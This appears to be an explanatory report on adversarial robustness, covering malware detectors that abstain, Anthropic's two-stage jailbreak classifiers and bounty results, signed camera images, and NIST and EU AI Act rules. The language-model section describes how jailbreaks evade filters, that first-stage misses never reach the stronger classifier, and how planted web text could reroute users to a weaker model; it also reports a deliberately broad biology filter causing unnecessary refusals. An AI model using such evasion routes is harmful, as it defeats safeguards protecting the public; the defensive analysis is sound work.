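A malware detector can label an app "malicious" whenever it would otherwise refuse to classify it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared this rule with setting suspicious Android apps aside for further analysis. With no attack, the strongest detector they tested, PAD-SMA, set aside 4.56% of apps and wrongly flagged 7.86% of the harmless apps among the rest. When it labelled every suspicious app malicious, it wrongly flagged 10.43% of harmless apps.

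When attackers didn't know about the check for suspicious apps, PAD-SMA set aside 96.68% of the altered malware and let 3.32% through. A review team that expected to see about one app in twenty would therefore receive nearly all of the attackers' submissions. Labelling the set-aside apps malicious keeps them out of the review queue. Malware writers then gain nothing by provoking a refusal, although someone who wants to keep a competitor's app out of the store might.

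In earlier tests, 15 attacks evaded the detector less than 16.55% of the time. Attackers who knew about the check evaded it 36.34% of the time with at most 10 changes to an app's features, 89.79% with at most 50, and 94.56% with no limit. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed lists of features rather than the apps themselves, so some of these changes may be hard to make in a working app.

Guarantees that cover only small changes suit malware poorly, since a file can change a great deal and remain just as harmful. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes detectors based on the kinds of change that attackers can make. The detector processes a file's features and then computes a score that can only rise as they increase. If attackers can add features but not remove them, they cannot lower the score. Such a detector never has to refuse an input, and its guarantee holds for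 large changes too, provided it has a correct description of what attackers can do. The proposed system learns this description from examples of past attacks.

### Language models: passing doubtful cases to a stronger filter

Developers of language models use classifiers to block requests for dangerous information, such as how to make biological weapons. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past these safeguards. Blocking too many harmless requests makes the product less useful, so developers can't have the filter block every uncertain case.

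*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage approach used by the AI company Anthropic. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange between user and model and passes doubtful ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The system can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage because flagging an exchange doesn't immediately block it. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.

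The weaker classifier uses about a third as much compute as the stronger one and passes a tenth of exchanges on to it, so screening an exchange takes an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the stronger classifier. Attackers who got all their exchanges passed on would raise that figure to 1.33 for those exchanges, about three times as much. This increase is modest compared with what they could cause in a system that relied on human reviewers. However, attacks that the weaker classifier misses never reach the stronger one.

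Anthropic paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would work on most of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 serious ones in 695,000 queries to an older system, which checked requests and answers separately. They found 2 in 226,000 queries to a single classifier that read the answer together with the request, and 5 in 569,000 queries to a two-stage version. The newer systems' rates are about half the older one's, but the counts are so small that the difference is very uncertain. None of the five jailbreaks drew full answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

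The final system adds a classifier that uses the language model's internal values, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Theoretical results suggest that, under cryptographic assumptions, no filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can catch every harmful request.

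Anthropic has added another fallback for its Claude Fable 5 model. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers it in the same conversation. Each block therefore does less harm to the user, so the filter can block more requests. The checks cover everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. Someone could presumably plant such text on a web page to send other people's requests to the weaker model.

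In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that a stronger filter against hacking also flags more ordinary programming and debugging requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why the company deliberately made its biology filter broad. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, so the company released the model with many unnecessary refusals and narrowed the filter later. This is the same kind of comparison as before, here between unnecessary refusals and a delayed release.

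### What can an operator claim?

Operators have to describe their protection to customers and regulators, and each kind of evidence supports a different claim.

| Evidence | What the operator can claim | What the operator can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate for the input received | No change to this input within the budget would alter the label | The label is right, or nobody has changed the input |
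| 60% certified accuracy on test images | About 60% of similar images keep their correct label under any change within the budget | A particular new image is one of them |
| A proof based on digital signatures | Anyone who often succeeds could also forge signatures | No successful attack exists |
| Failed attacks | These attacks failed under these conditions | Other attacks will fail too |

A certificate issued while the system is running cannot guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, though Lorenz and colleagues write that it can. The reason is the one Cullen and colleagues gave, and the poisoning experiments contain an example. At a budget of 0.05, some of the networks trained for certification received certificates for 93.6% of digits with the white square. Across the five budgets tested, such networks labelled an average of only 8.8% of these digits correctly, so many of the certificates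 must have been for wrong labels.

A claim based on tests should state the number of trials as well as the conditions. Wang and colleagues tried each combination of car, sign and attack three times, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three trials about 5% of the time. The many failures together are good evidence that these attacks don't work reliably on most of the cars, but three failures are weak evidence about any one combination.

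### Signing what the sensor records

A camera can sign each image with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the car's computer can check the signature before using the image. As in the earlier construction with signed inputs, anyone who alters the image between the camera and the computer would have to forge a signature. The camera should also sign the time and a counter so that an attacker can't replay an old, validly signed image of another road.

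Signing doesn't protect against a change to the scene. If someone puts a sticker or an infrared pattern on a stop sign, the camera takes an accurate picture of the altered sign and signs the picture. The signature proves which camera took the picture and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the stop sign looked as it should.

A car also needs a fallback for when it rejects an image with a damaged signature. Signing images is worthwhile where attackers might tamper with cables, networks or stored recordings, but most published attacks on road-sign readers change what the camera sees, which signing doesn't prevent.

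### Standards and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance and sets no minimum level of robustness. It separates attacks meant to disrupt a system's availability from those meant to cause wrong outputs, so an operator who follows it should also test for forced refusals. Against adversarial examples, NIST points to adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, but notes that these defences reduce accuracy or need more computation. It also recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks. Cullen and colleagues add that NIST's separate risk-management framework and the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 both call for continuous risk monitoring, which a one-time certificate can't provide.

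Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an acceptable error rate or a type of proof, or require a classifier to be able to refuse. Article 14 requires human oversight, including, where appropriate, a way to halt the system in a safe state. For a moving car, the designer has to decide what a safe state is.

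Article 15 probably doesn't apply directly to any of the three deployed cases. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, although future rules on AI safety components in vehicles must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account. Its recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, and that exclusion probably covers malware detectors. Separate provisions, which have applied since August 2025, require adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose language models.

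Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators should check the amended text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.
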